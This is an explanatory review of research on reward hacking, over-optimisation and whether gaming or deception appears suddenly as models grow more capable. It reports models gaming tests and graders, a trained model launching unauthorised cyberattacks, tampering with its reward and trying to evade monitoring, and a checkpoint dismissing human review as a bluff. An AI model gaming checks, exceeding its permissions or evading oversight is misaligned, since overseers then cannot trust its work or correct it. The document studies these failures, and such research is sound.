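### Jumps that come from the measure

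Some apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Threshold arguments often rely on such cases. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) responded that most of the jumps come from the choice of metric.

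If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability roughly p⁵. As p climbs from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly to a researcher who counts only perfect answers.

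Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified.

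Two papers challenge this objection. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth metrics can mislead too. One such metric, the Brier score, measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the same option scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The drop looks like great progress, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the paper's plots of performance against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, some abilities appear only past a tipping point, even with continuous metrics.

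The metric objection does not rule out a sudden switch in training, because the rater's score is itself all-or-nothing. Suppose a convincing fabrication needs ten details that all fit together. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time succeeds in 60% of attempts, and one that gets each right 99.5% of the time succeeds in 95%. Somewhere between them, success passes 91% and stark deception becomes worthwhile. A researcher who counts consistent details instead would see smooth progress, but training still responds to the rater, who gives a detected fabrication a score of 1 regardless of how many details were right.

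When an all-or-nothing measure is part of the reward, it is a real cause of sudden change, not just an artefact on a researcher's graph. The objection therefore does little to show that behaviour would change gradually. It is a much better reply to the claim that the change must come without warning, since the skills behind it can improve smoothly and researchers can measure them beforehand.

### Telling a sudden switch from a steep one

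A KL-penalised optimum never jumps, so the threshold claim is more useful as a claim about how small an increase in capability takes gaming from rare to common. If gaming rises from 10% to 90% of cases over a smaller increase than the one between successive models, developers will experience it as a switch, whatever the shape of the curve in between. Researchers could test for a real switch by training several models between the last well-behaved one and the first badly behaved one, with the same data, graders and training length, so that only capability varied. If these models gamed at intermediate rates, that would show a steep slope. If the rates still clustered near the two extremes however closely the models were spaced, that would be evidence for a switch.

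In the column for β = 0.1, the early sign of trouble is a rise in deception from 0.6% to 2%, which takes a large sample to detect. A test of 100 answers from the first model would find no deception more than half the time, and separating the two rates by two standard errors takes about 700 answers from each model. Plotting the log-odds of deception instead of the percentage also helps. Under the KL-weighted policy, the log-odds rise in a straight line as the reward advantage grows, so a steep but continuous rise would be visible while the percentages were still tiny. A break in the line would need another explanation, such as a new strategy.

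Researchers should also look at each kind of task separately, because an average can mislead in both directions. Fifty sharp switches at fifty different levels of capability add up to a smooth curve. If many unrelated tasks switched in the same model, that would point to a single general strategy. Researchers also need to record the score and the independently judged quality as two curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the gap between them depends on the units of the score, so a change of scale can widen the gap even if the behaviour stays the same.

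Researchers could test whether the penalty for detected deception keeps a model honest by changing that penalty and retraining the model. With Steinhardt's ratings, raising the score for a detected deception from 1 to 4 lowers the break-even success rate from 91% to 80%. A model that succeeds 85% of the time should then start to deceive after retraining, with no gain in capability. If it did, this would show that the model could already fool its raters before deception scored better than honesty.

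## What over-optimisation curves show

In experiments that train a policy ever harder towards an imperfect score, true quality often rises at first and later falls. Training past the point where the fall begins is called *over-optimisation*. Many of these quality curves are smooth, which people who expect gradual change can cite as evidence, while those who expect sudden change can cite experiments in which true quality dropped abruptly as agents became more capable.

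### A gold model in place of people

Plotting such a curve with human raters takes a very large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the human with a "gold" reward model, whose score they treated as the true quality of an answer. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. They could then measure the gold score at every stage of optimisation.

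They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

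best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β times that distance. Dividing each curve by its own peak removes α and β:

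| Distance d, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

A developer who overshoots the peak by a fifth therefore loses very little. The decline steepens after that, but neither curve contains a cliff.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If the proxy's errors were independent random noise, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. If that noise varied as much as quality itself, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. They think this effect lowers α. They attribute the gold score's eventual fall instead to the policy producing kinds of answers the proxy never saw in training, and they think β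 mostly reflects this. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as proxy size increased.

Collecting fresh labels during optimisation should also help. If developers split the same distance into k rounds and train a new proxy for each, then under the formula the peak is k times further out and k times higher. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when k is large.

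Most of the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

They found no equally clean rule for the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

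√min(log M, K)

The ceiling grows with the square root of log M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million, which doubles log M, raises it by only about 41%. A KL budget much larger than log M adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise. But for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well.

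The theory allows for random rating noise but not for systematic error. It also assumes that the starting policy carries no information about which answers score well. A pretrained model that can already predict what raters like violates that assumption, and the threshold argument is about such models. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted the answers of a fixed model and left human preferences and policy training to future work.

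### Larger policies against the same proxy

The result on policy size most favours the gradual view. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy, and thought the larger one might over-optimise substantially faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost identical, and a much larger proxy gave similar results.

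This is evidence against the idea that any increase in capability makes a policy exploit its evaluator more, but it is thin because it compares only two sizes of a model family from 2020. Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and that their scaling laws might break down once models could. They mention phase changes as a possibility.

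In a newer experiment, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*) trained policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to write stories. They used language models as judges and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the gold ratings of the two larger policies peaked earlier than those of the smaller ones. The 8-billion policy peaked near step 130 of about 460, the 4-billion policy near step 320, and the smaller ones near the end.

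The two findings may be compatible. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far, whereas the story-writing comparison used policies trained for the same number of steps. If a larger policy moves further along the same curve with each step, it will peak at an earlier step without being any better at finding flaws. This explanation may not hold, because the larger policy in the 2022 experiment moved less per step. Either way, a developer who trains every model for the same number of steps could see good results from small models and over-optimisation from a large one.

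### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied capability much more widely. (The third author is the Steinhardt who later calculated the 91% threshold for stark deception.) They used four simulated environments:

- controlling self-driving cars in highway traffic
- setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak
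- giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes
- playing the Atari game Riverraid

The experiments used nine flawed rewards, each paired with a true reward that the agents never received in training. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations.

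True reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a visibly different strategy, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Three of these were in traffic tasks and one was in the COVID simulation.

In one traffic case, the developers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little, while large networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and never merge. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the slip road. If it merges, all 20 might travel at 10 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other 19 might travel at 11, which raises the average across all 20 cars to 10.45. Stopping the car then earns a higher reward, even though that car never completes its journey.

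In other cases, increasing network size did not cause this harm. In Riverraid, one flawed reward favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also earned more of the true reward.

These are the best-known examples of a threshold in capability, and they show that one can occur. But the agents were small networks trained from scratch on rewards given by fixed formulas, so they had no evaluator's beliefs to predict. Larger agents were presumably better at finding and carrying out the exploit. The evidence that the drops were sudden rather than steep is also limited. Pan and colleagues assembled collections of policies for detecting such failures, but these contain only 10 to 23 policies per case, after they left out ambiguous ones.

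In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found something similar in language models that write programs. They rewarded the models for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the complete set of tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete set rose to 86%.

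That collapse happened within one training run, so it does not show a threshold in capability. Beigi and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from the same family and report a scale threshold for hacking. This is closer to the evidence the threshold claim needs, but four widely spaced sizes aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

### Why the best policy can jump

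*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain both the rise and fall of true reward and the possibility of a jump. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point in space, and together the points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. A reward is a direction in that space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far it lies in that direction, so at least one of the best policies is always at a corner.

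A small change in the reward can change which corner is best. Suppose policy A scores 6 for speed and 9 for safety, policy B scores 9 and 5, and every other policy lies on the line between them or below it. The developers reward a weighted average of the two scores. When the weight on speed is 57%, A wins by 7.29 to 7.28. At 58%, B wins by 7.32 to 7.26, so raising the weight by one percentage point lowers the best policy's safety score from 9 to 5.

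Training takes a path through the polytope. Inside it, the path can go straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward as long as the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward. Because the path is continuous, the true reward may switch abruptly from rising to falling, but its value doesn't jump.

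The jump therefore occurs when developers change the reward and retrain to the optimum, not while one policy moves along its path. This account leaves out capability, since every agent in it can choose from the same set of policies. The traffic results suggest extending it to networks of different sizes. If a larger network can carry out the policy at some corner and a smaller one cannot, the best available policy could jump as the network grows, even though the reward stays the same.

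Karwowski and colleagues ran their experiments in small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the fall, which requires an assumed upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Because it must work for every true reward within the assumed angle, it often stops while the actual one is still rising.

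### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy where the proxy is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that it can completely fail to protect true quality. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how common extremely large errors are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are rare but still far more common than in a bell curve.

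Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than t points is 1/t³. The starting model then overshoots 1,000 points in one answer in a billion. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.15. If the answers are instead overrated by more than a million points, one in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Nearly all the policy's answers are unchanged, so its true quality is nearly unchanged too. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, gaining 10 points from error would require a divergence of at least 50.

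If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty instead lets true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

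Light-tailed errors don't explain why the gold score falls. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors depend on true quality. In their example, the errors vary widely for mediocre answers and are zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but almost all the highest scores go to overrated mediocre answers, so selecting strongly for score yields mediocre answers. A blind spot that covers only some kinds of answer has the same effect.

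These theorems establish which policies exist, but a training algorithm may never find those policies. A rating scale from 1 to 7 also rules out the extreme version, because nobody can overrate an answer by more than 6 points, though there is no such limit for an agent rewarded with trading profits.

### From one training run to many models

Each smooth curve is for a single model as training moves it further from its starting point, whereas the threshold claim is about what happens as models become more capable. Every model in a series could have a smooth curve even if β changed abruptly from one model to the next.

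The formula for reinforcement learning limits what else could cause a sudden decline in true quality. If α = 1 and a developer always stops at d = 20, the gain in true quality is 8.0 when β is 0.2, 5.0 when it is 0.25, 2.0 when it is 0.3 and −1.0 when it is 0.35. The gain falls in proportion to the increase in β. So if greater capability raised β gradually, true quality at a given distance would also decline gradually. A sudden decline would require a sudden change in β or a breakdown of the formula, and the two policy sizes tested in 2022 showed little sign of either.

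Comparisons between finished models have not revealed a common threshold. *SpecBench* (2026) tests agents on long programming tasks and compares their results on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results tended to be smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time, but a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. On its nine ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often.

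These results count against a simple rule that stronger models hack more. They are weak evidence about the effect of capability itself, because developers also change their data, graders and safety training between models. A stronger model may also have less to gain from cheating on a task it can do.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares training runs more directly, in a test with a fake reward that models could exploit by using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner, but those that did not reason also ended up close to the maximum. In this case, the added ability to reason affected when the hacking started much more than how far it went.

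The kind of exploit may also change. Wang and colleagues expect capable policies to move from exploiting surface features such as length to fabricating reasoning, then to exploiting the judge's biases, and finally to tampering with tests and tools. Measuring only the overall rate of exploits could miss this shift, because the rate could stay flat while the kind of exploit changes.

### When the measure shares the raters' errors

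Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI plotted an over-optimisation curve using human judgements in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), before anyone used gold models. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts under KL penalties of different strengths, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Weak optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model's predictions kept rising while people's preference fell, until the two were negatively correlated. The most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

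This inverted U came up in the debate over item 20 of Yudkowsky's list, as evidence that a KL penalty has practical value. Wentworth objected that the study measures success by human ratings, so it can't detect cases where the ratings are wrong. Raters might reward an answer with detailed citations that nobody has time to check, or advice that works well for a year and does great harm over thirty, as leaded petrol did. Training would reinforce both, and both would appear as improvements on the curve.

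He is right about what the curve measures. It turned down because people noticed that "pls halp" was bad. The fall therefore shows the reward model mispredicting its raters, whereas the threshold argument is mainly about raters misjudging answers. The study still supports the modest claim made for it, that staying close to the starting model limits the first kind of failure.

An earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought were fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their own raters closely. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. This makes careless rating a less likely explanation of the results, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that raters and researchers share.

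Replacing the human with a gold model doesn't remove the limitation. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people intend, and they cite the robot hand of 2017 as an example. Within the experiment, the gold model cannot be wrong, because its score defines quality. The proxy and gold models may also share weaknesses, and a policy that exploited a shared weakness would raise both scores. The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with votes on human-written stories 79% of the time, but nobody knows how well it matches readers' opinions of stories that a policy has optimised. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive overall.

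A gold model's errors may also differ in kind from a person's. It does not get tired or become suspicious after being fooled, so in some ways it is easier to fool. But, as Burns and colleagues warned, pretraining may make people's mistakes easier to predict than another model's. Pretraining therefore probably gave the larger policy in the 2022 experiment little advantage in predicting its evaluator, but it might give one to a larger policy trained on human ratings.

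## How a model in training finds an evaluator's blind spots

A policy can over-optimise a flawed score only after it has come across a flaw. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the policy has already produced and the evaluator has rewarded. If the evaluator would accept a certain kind of worthless answer but the policy never gives one, training can't teach the policy to use that flaw.

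The formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy raises the probability of every high-scoring answer, however rare, but a real training run adjusts the policy only on the answers it samples. If the starting model produces a certain exploit once in a million answers and the run samples 76,800 answers, the exploit will appear in only about 7% of such runs, no matter how well it would score.

On a gradual reading of the threshold argument, policies find blind spots one at a time by chance, as the robot hand did in 2017, so gaming increases with each discovery. On a sudden reading, a model that can reason about its evaluator works out what the evaluator will miss and tries it. Many blind spots that it would hardly ever find by chance could then become discoverable at about the same level of capability.

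### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how a model finds blind spots by chance. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Earlier research had shown that such judges sometimes accept empty or formulaic answers that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind and wanted to predict, before training, which one the model would exploit first.

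Their prediction rests on a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = answers per training step × policy's rate of producing the pattern × judge's rate of wrongly accepting it

A pattern's exposure is the average number of rewards per step that it would earn at the start of training. In one run, the policy gave 256 answers per step, 2.13% of them followed a certain pattern, and the judge accepted that pattern 61% of the time. Its exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. A second pattern fooled the judge 90% of the time but appeared in only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern first, from step 60, although the second fooled the judge more often.

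The policy almost never found a flaw on its own. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. When Lyu and colleagues trained it against a judge they knew to be vulnerable, it gave 5 such answers in 76,800 and never began to exploit a flaw.

They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each pattern. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the model, so that each pattern was rare in one version and common in another while the judge's bias toward it stayed the same.

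The 36 main runs used seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges with the three versions of the policy and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy.
- 9 runs tested whether the predictions carried over to three more judges.
- 3 runs used a policy without planted patterns.

Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that fooled the judge with it had risen by five percentage points at two checks in a row. In all 12 runs where this happened, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only 6 of them, and the pattern that the policy most often produced came first in only 2.

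Exploitation began at a step roughly proportional to one over exposure, so doubling the exposure about halved the wait. Patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then. A pattern apparently needs some hundreds of rewards to take hold, and exposure measures how quickly it starts to collect them. Six further runs had only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. For the run with an exposure of 3.3, the fitted rule predicted that exploitation would begin at step 82, within a window from 44 to 153. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit, and exploitation began within the predicted window but earlier than the predicted step.

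A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in one run.

Blocking a flaw also delayed exploitation only slightly. In two runs, the researchers rejected the winning pattern by rule and trained again, and another pattern took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Once the first pattern fills most of the policy's answers, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. A policy can therefore move from a common exploit to a more reliable one with no information about the judge except the rewards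 it gives.

These results fit the gradual reading well, but they cover only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14 already known patterns. Lyu and colleagues also set the starting rates themselves, so their experiment shows what follows from a given rate of producing an exploit, but not how capable models come to have such rates.

### Why exploits take hold on hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 came to nothing.

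The explanation is probably the training algorithm, GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An accepted answer gets more weight when fewer of the others are accepted. It gets a weight of about 2.5 if the judge accepts only that answer out of eight, but about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven, so the same trick receives seven times as much reinforcement in the first case. In the training runs, the judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the weight on hard problems. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

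Greater capability could therefore reduce gaming. A better model solves more of its training problems honestly, so each accepted exploit stands out less. But developers also give better models harder problems, which restores the exploits' advantage. The effect depends on how difficult the tasks are relative to the model, and that may rise or fall as models improve.

### Predicting when gaming takes over a run

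Exposure is used to compare flaws within a run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when gaming would dominate the whole run. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with weak tests, in a total of 325 runs. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers gamed the tests.

The starting rate of gaming did not determine when this happened. Some policies that gamed more often at first took much longer to reach the halfway point than policies that gamed less. Sampling more answers per prompt made the onset earlier, as the exposure formula would suggest, since each step then gives the policy more chances to find an exploit. Presenting easy problems first also tended to make it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few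 correct answers compete with the exploit.

For each training problem, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, games the tests or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers using these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities by amounts estimated from real runs. Gaming one problem can also make gaming more likely on others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight training recipes. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much. The researchers also used the simulator to choose problem orderings that delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with standard ones.

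The success of this transfer is modest evidence against a threshold. Gaming spread in much the same way in the larger model as in the smaller one, so the process does not seem to have changed abruptly between the two sizes. But the larger model has only about seven times as many parameters, and the simulator has to start from that model's own measured rates of gaming. The simulator assigns a small arbitrary probability to any behaviour missing from the initial samples, so it does not test whether a model will discover an exploit it has never produced.

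One of its results also complicates the exposure account. In one environment, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the weak tests were fairly common, and deliberate-looking shortcuts were much rarer. The shortcuts still came to dominate, presumably because a shortcut works on many problems, whereas a particular programming mistake passes the tests on only one. Researchers who measured exposure problem by problem would miss this advantage.

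### A tipping point in the share of gamed answers

A mathematical analysis by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explains how gaming can feed on itself. They consider an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are gamed. Under idealised training, q grows exactly when

L + q · D > 0

D measures how much the changes to the policy that produce more gamed answers differ from those that produce more correct ones, and it is never negative. The term q · D represents the feedback, since each update pushes the policy more towards gaming when more of the rewarded answers are gamed. L measures what Moya and colleagues call leakage. It is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour gamed answers over correct ones, and negative if they favour correct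 answers.

When L is negative, the condition gives a tipping point at q = −L/D. For example, if L is −0.2 and D is 1, the tipping point is 20%, so a gamed share of 19% shrinks and a share of 21% grows. In the simplest case, a model chooses among one correct, one gamed and one rejected answer. If the gamed answer is already more common than the correct one, it becomes more common still relative to it, and the same holds for the correct answer if it starts ahead.

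The researchers simulated a somewhat richer choice problem, varying the share of accepted answers that were gamed at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. The reward rose in all three cases.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two. Each prompt included a ready-made answer with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. At first, the model gave a mixture of correct, gamed and rejected answers. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They prove that no method using only the checker's verdicts can reliably correct this, because the verdicts are the same for gamed and correct answers. When they added independent checks of a quarter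 of the accepted answers, the trained model was correct 95.2% of the time.

In this mechanism, gamed and correct answers earn the same reward, whereas under the penalty for failed deception, deception has to score better than honesty before a policy switches to it. The ideal KL-penalised policy would multiply the probabilities of gamed and correct answers by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged, so any shift between them comes from the path that training takes.

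A tipping point of this kind could produce a real jump between models. If successive generations started training with slightly higher shares of gamed answers, the last generation below the tipping point and the first above it could finish with very different shares. However, L and D change during training, and the tipping point may not lie between 0 and 1. L and D also differ between tasks, so tasks would probably tip at different times, which would again make the overall change more gradual.

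### From easy gaming to harder kinds

If learning one exploit makes others more likely, a policy does not have to discover each one separately. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues, gave an early demonstration of this, in which models that had learned easier kinds of gaming went on to harder ones. Moya and colleagues cite it as evidence that learned gaming can generalise to tampering with the reward.

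In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself.

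Golechha and colleagues trained four openly available models in environments with known flaws. Some of the models that learned to game their coding tests also misbehaved badly elsewhere, but not consistently across models or tests.

Through generalisation, a model that finds one exploit by chance can become more likely to produce others it has never tried, so it relies less on chance to find them. One exploit can therefore lead to a series of others within a single run. The model still has to find the first one, though, and in these experiments the researchers gave it plenty of opportunities to do so.

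### Whether knowledge removes the bottleneck

The exposure formula makes the sudden reading more precise. Suppose a judge has 50 blind spots, and the policy hits each one by chance once in 100,000 answers. If the judge accepts each exploit 80% of the time, each blind spot has an exposure of 0.002 at 256 answers per step, and all 50 together have an exposure of only 0.1. Now suppose that in 1% of its answers the policy predicts what the judge would accept and gives that answer, again succeeding 80% of the time. This strategy has an exposure of 2.0. The lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw a pattern take hold in their main runs was 1.9.

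A model learns in pretraining how people generally judge writing, but the strategy also requires it to act on that knowledge occasionally without being rewarded for it. The study by Golechha and colleagues suggests that models don't automatically act on what they know. The researchers trained their four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws in the coding environments. The models learned the information, but before reinforcement learning most were no more likely to game the tests than the original models, unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

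The researchers then used reinforcement learning without mentioning the flaws. Two of the four models learned to exploit them, though the settings encouraged all four to explore. When the prompt described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them, all four learned to exploit them anyway at most strengths of the KL penalty. The two that failed to learn this without a hint were from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. OpenAI had already put them through later stages of training, which may explain this result better than a lack of ability does.

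*Countdown-Code* (2026), an experiment with arithmetic puzzles and a flawed test program, shows how much gaming can depend on the prompt. Two models that received a hint about the flaw exploited it in nearly 100% of cases during training, but almost stopped when the researchers removed the hint afterwards. Studies whose prompts contain similar hints, such as *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), are useful for finding out what gaming leads to, but they can't show how hard it is for a model to discover a flaw without help.

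A model might also work out by reasoning what the grader will reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests a simple version of this on models from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The prompt gives a direct instruction but also hints that an odd number will earn the reward. A checkpoint from late in training followed the hint more often than an earlier one. It also followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but not hints about a "cost" or "loss". It deciphered a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

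Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt made it almost certain that someone would check, and in some cases its written reasoning described the threat of human review as a bluff. Calculations of when deception benefits a model usually assume that the model makes sensible estimates of its chances of being caught, and this one apparently did not always do so.

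In a comment under the post, marked as personal opinion, a co-author concludes that it was much more feasible than the co-author had expected for models of about late 2024 to "explore into" strategies for gaming their training. This opinion is informed by long inspection of the model's reasoning in many environments. The toy environment by itself is weaker evidence because its hint reveals which answer earns the reward. The model has to decide whether to act on that information, but it does not have to discover a blind spot.

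Varied training could make reasoning about reward common even if it starts out rare. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch, assumes that such reasoning gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do. Under these assumptions, a greater variety of tasks can offset a lower starting probability. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the reasoning becoming common and staying rare is roughly a straight line. The threshold therefore depends on the variety of the training as well as on the model. One commenter suggested that reasoning about reward might also help a model explore, but added that narrower motives might make the best exploits easier to notice.

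Limited exploration can also keep a policy from finding the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds where the visible reward differed from the real goal. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled into it before discovering the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem. Capability can therefore speed up gaming because the first thing a capable model tries already earns reward.

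### A takeover in one run and a threshold across models

In these experiments, an exploit often stays rare for a long time during a training run, then spreads within a few dozen steps once it has been rewarded enough. Like any change within a single run, this sudden spread is not in itself evidence for the threshold claim.

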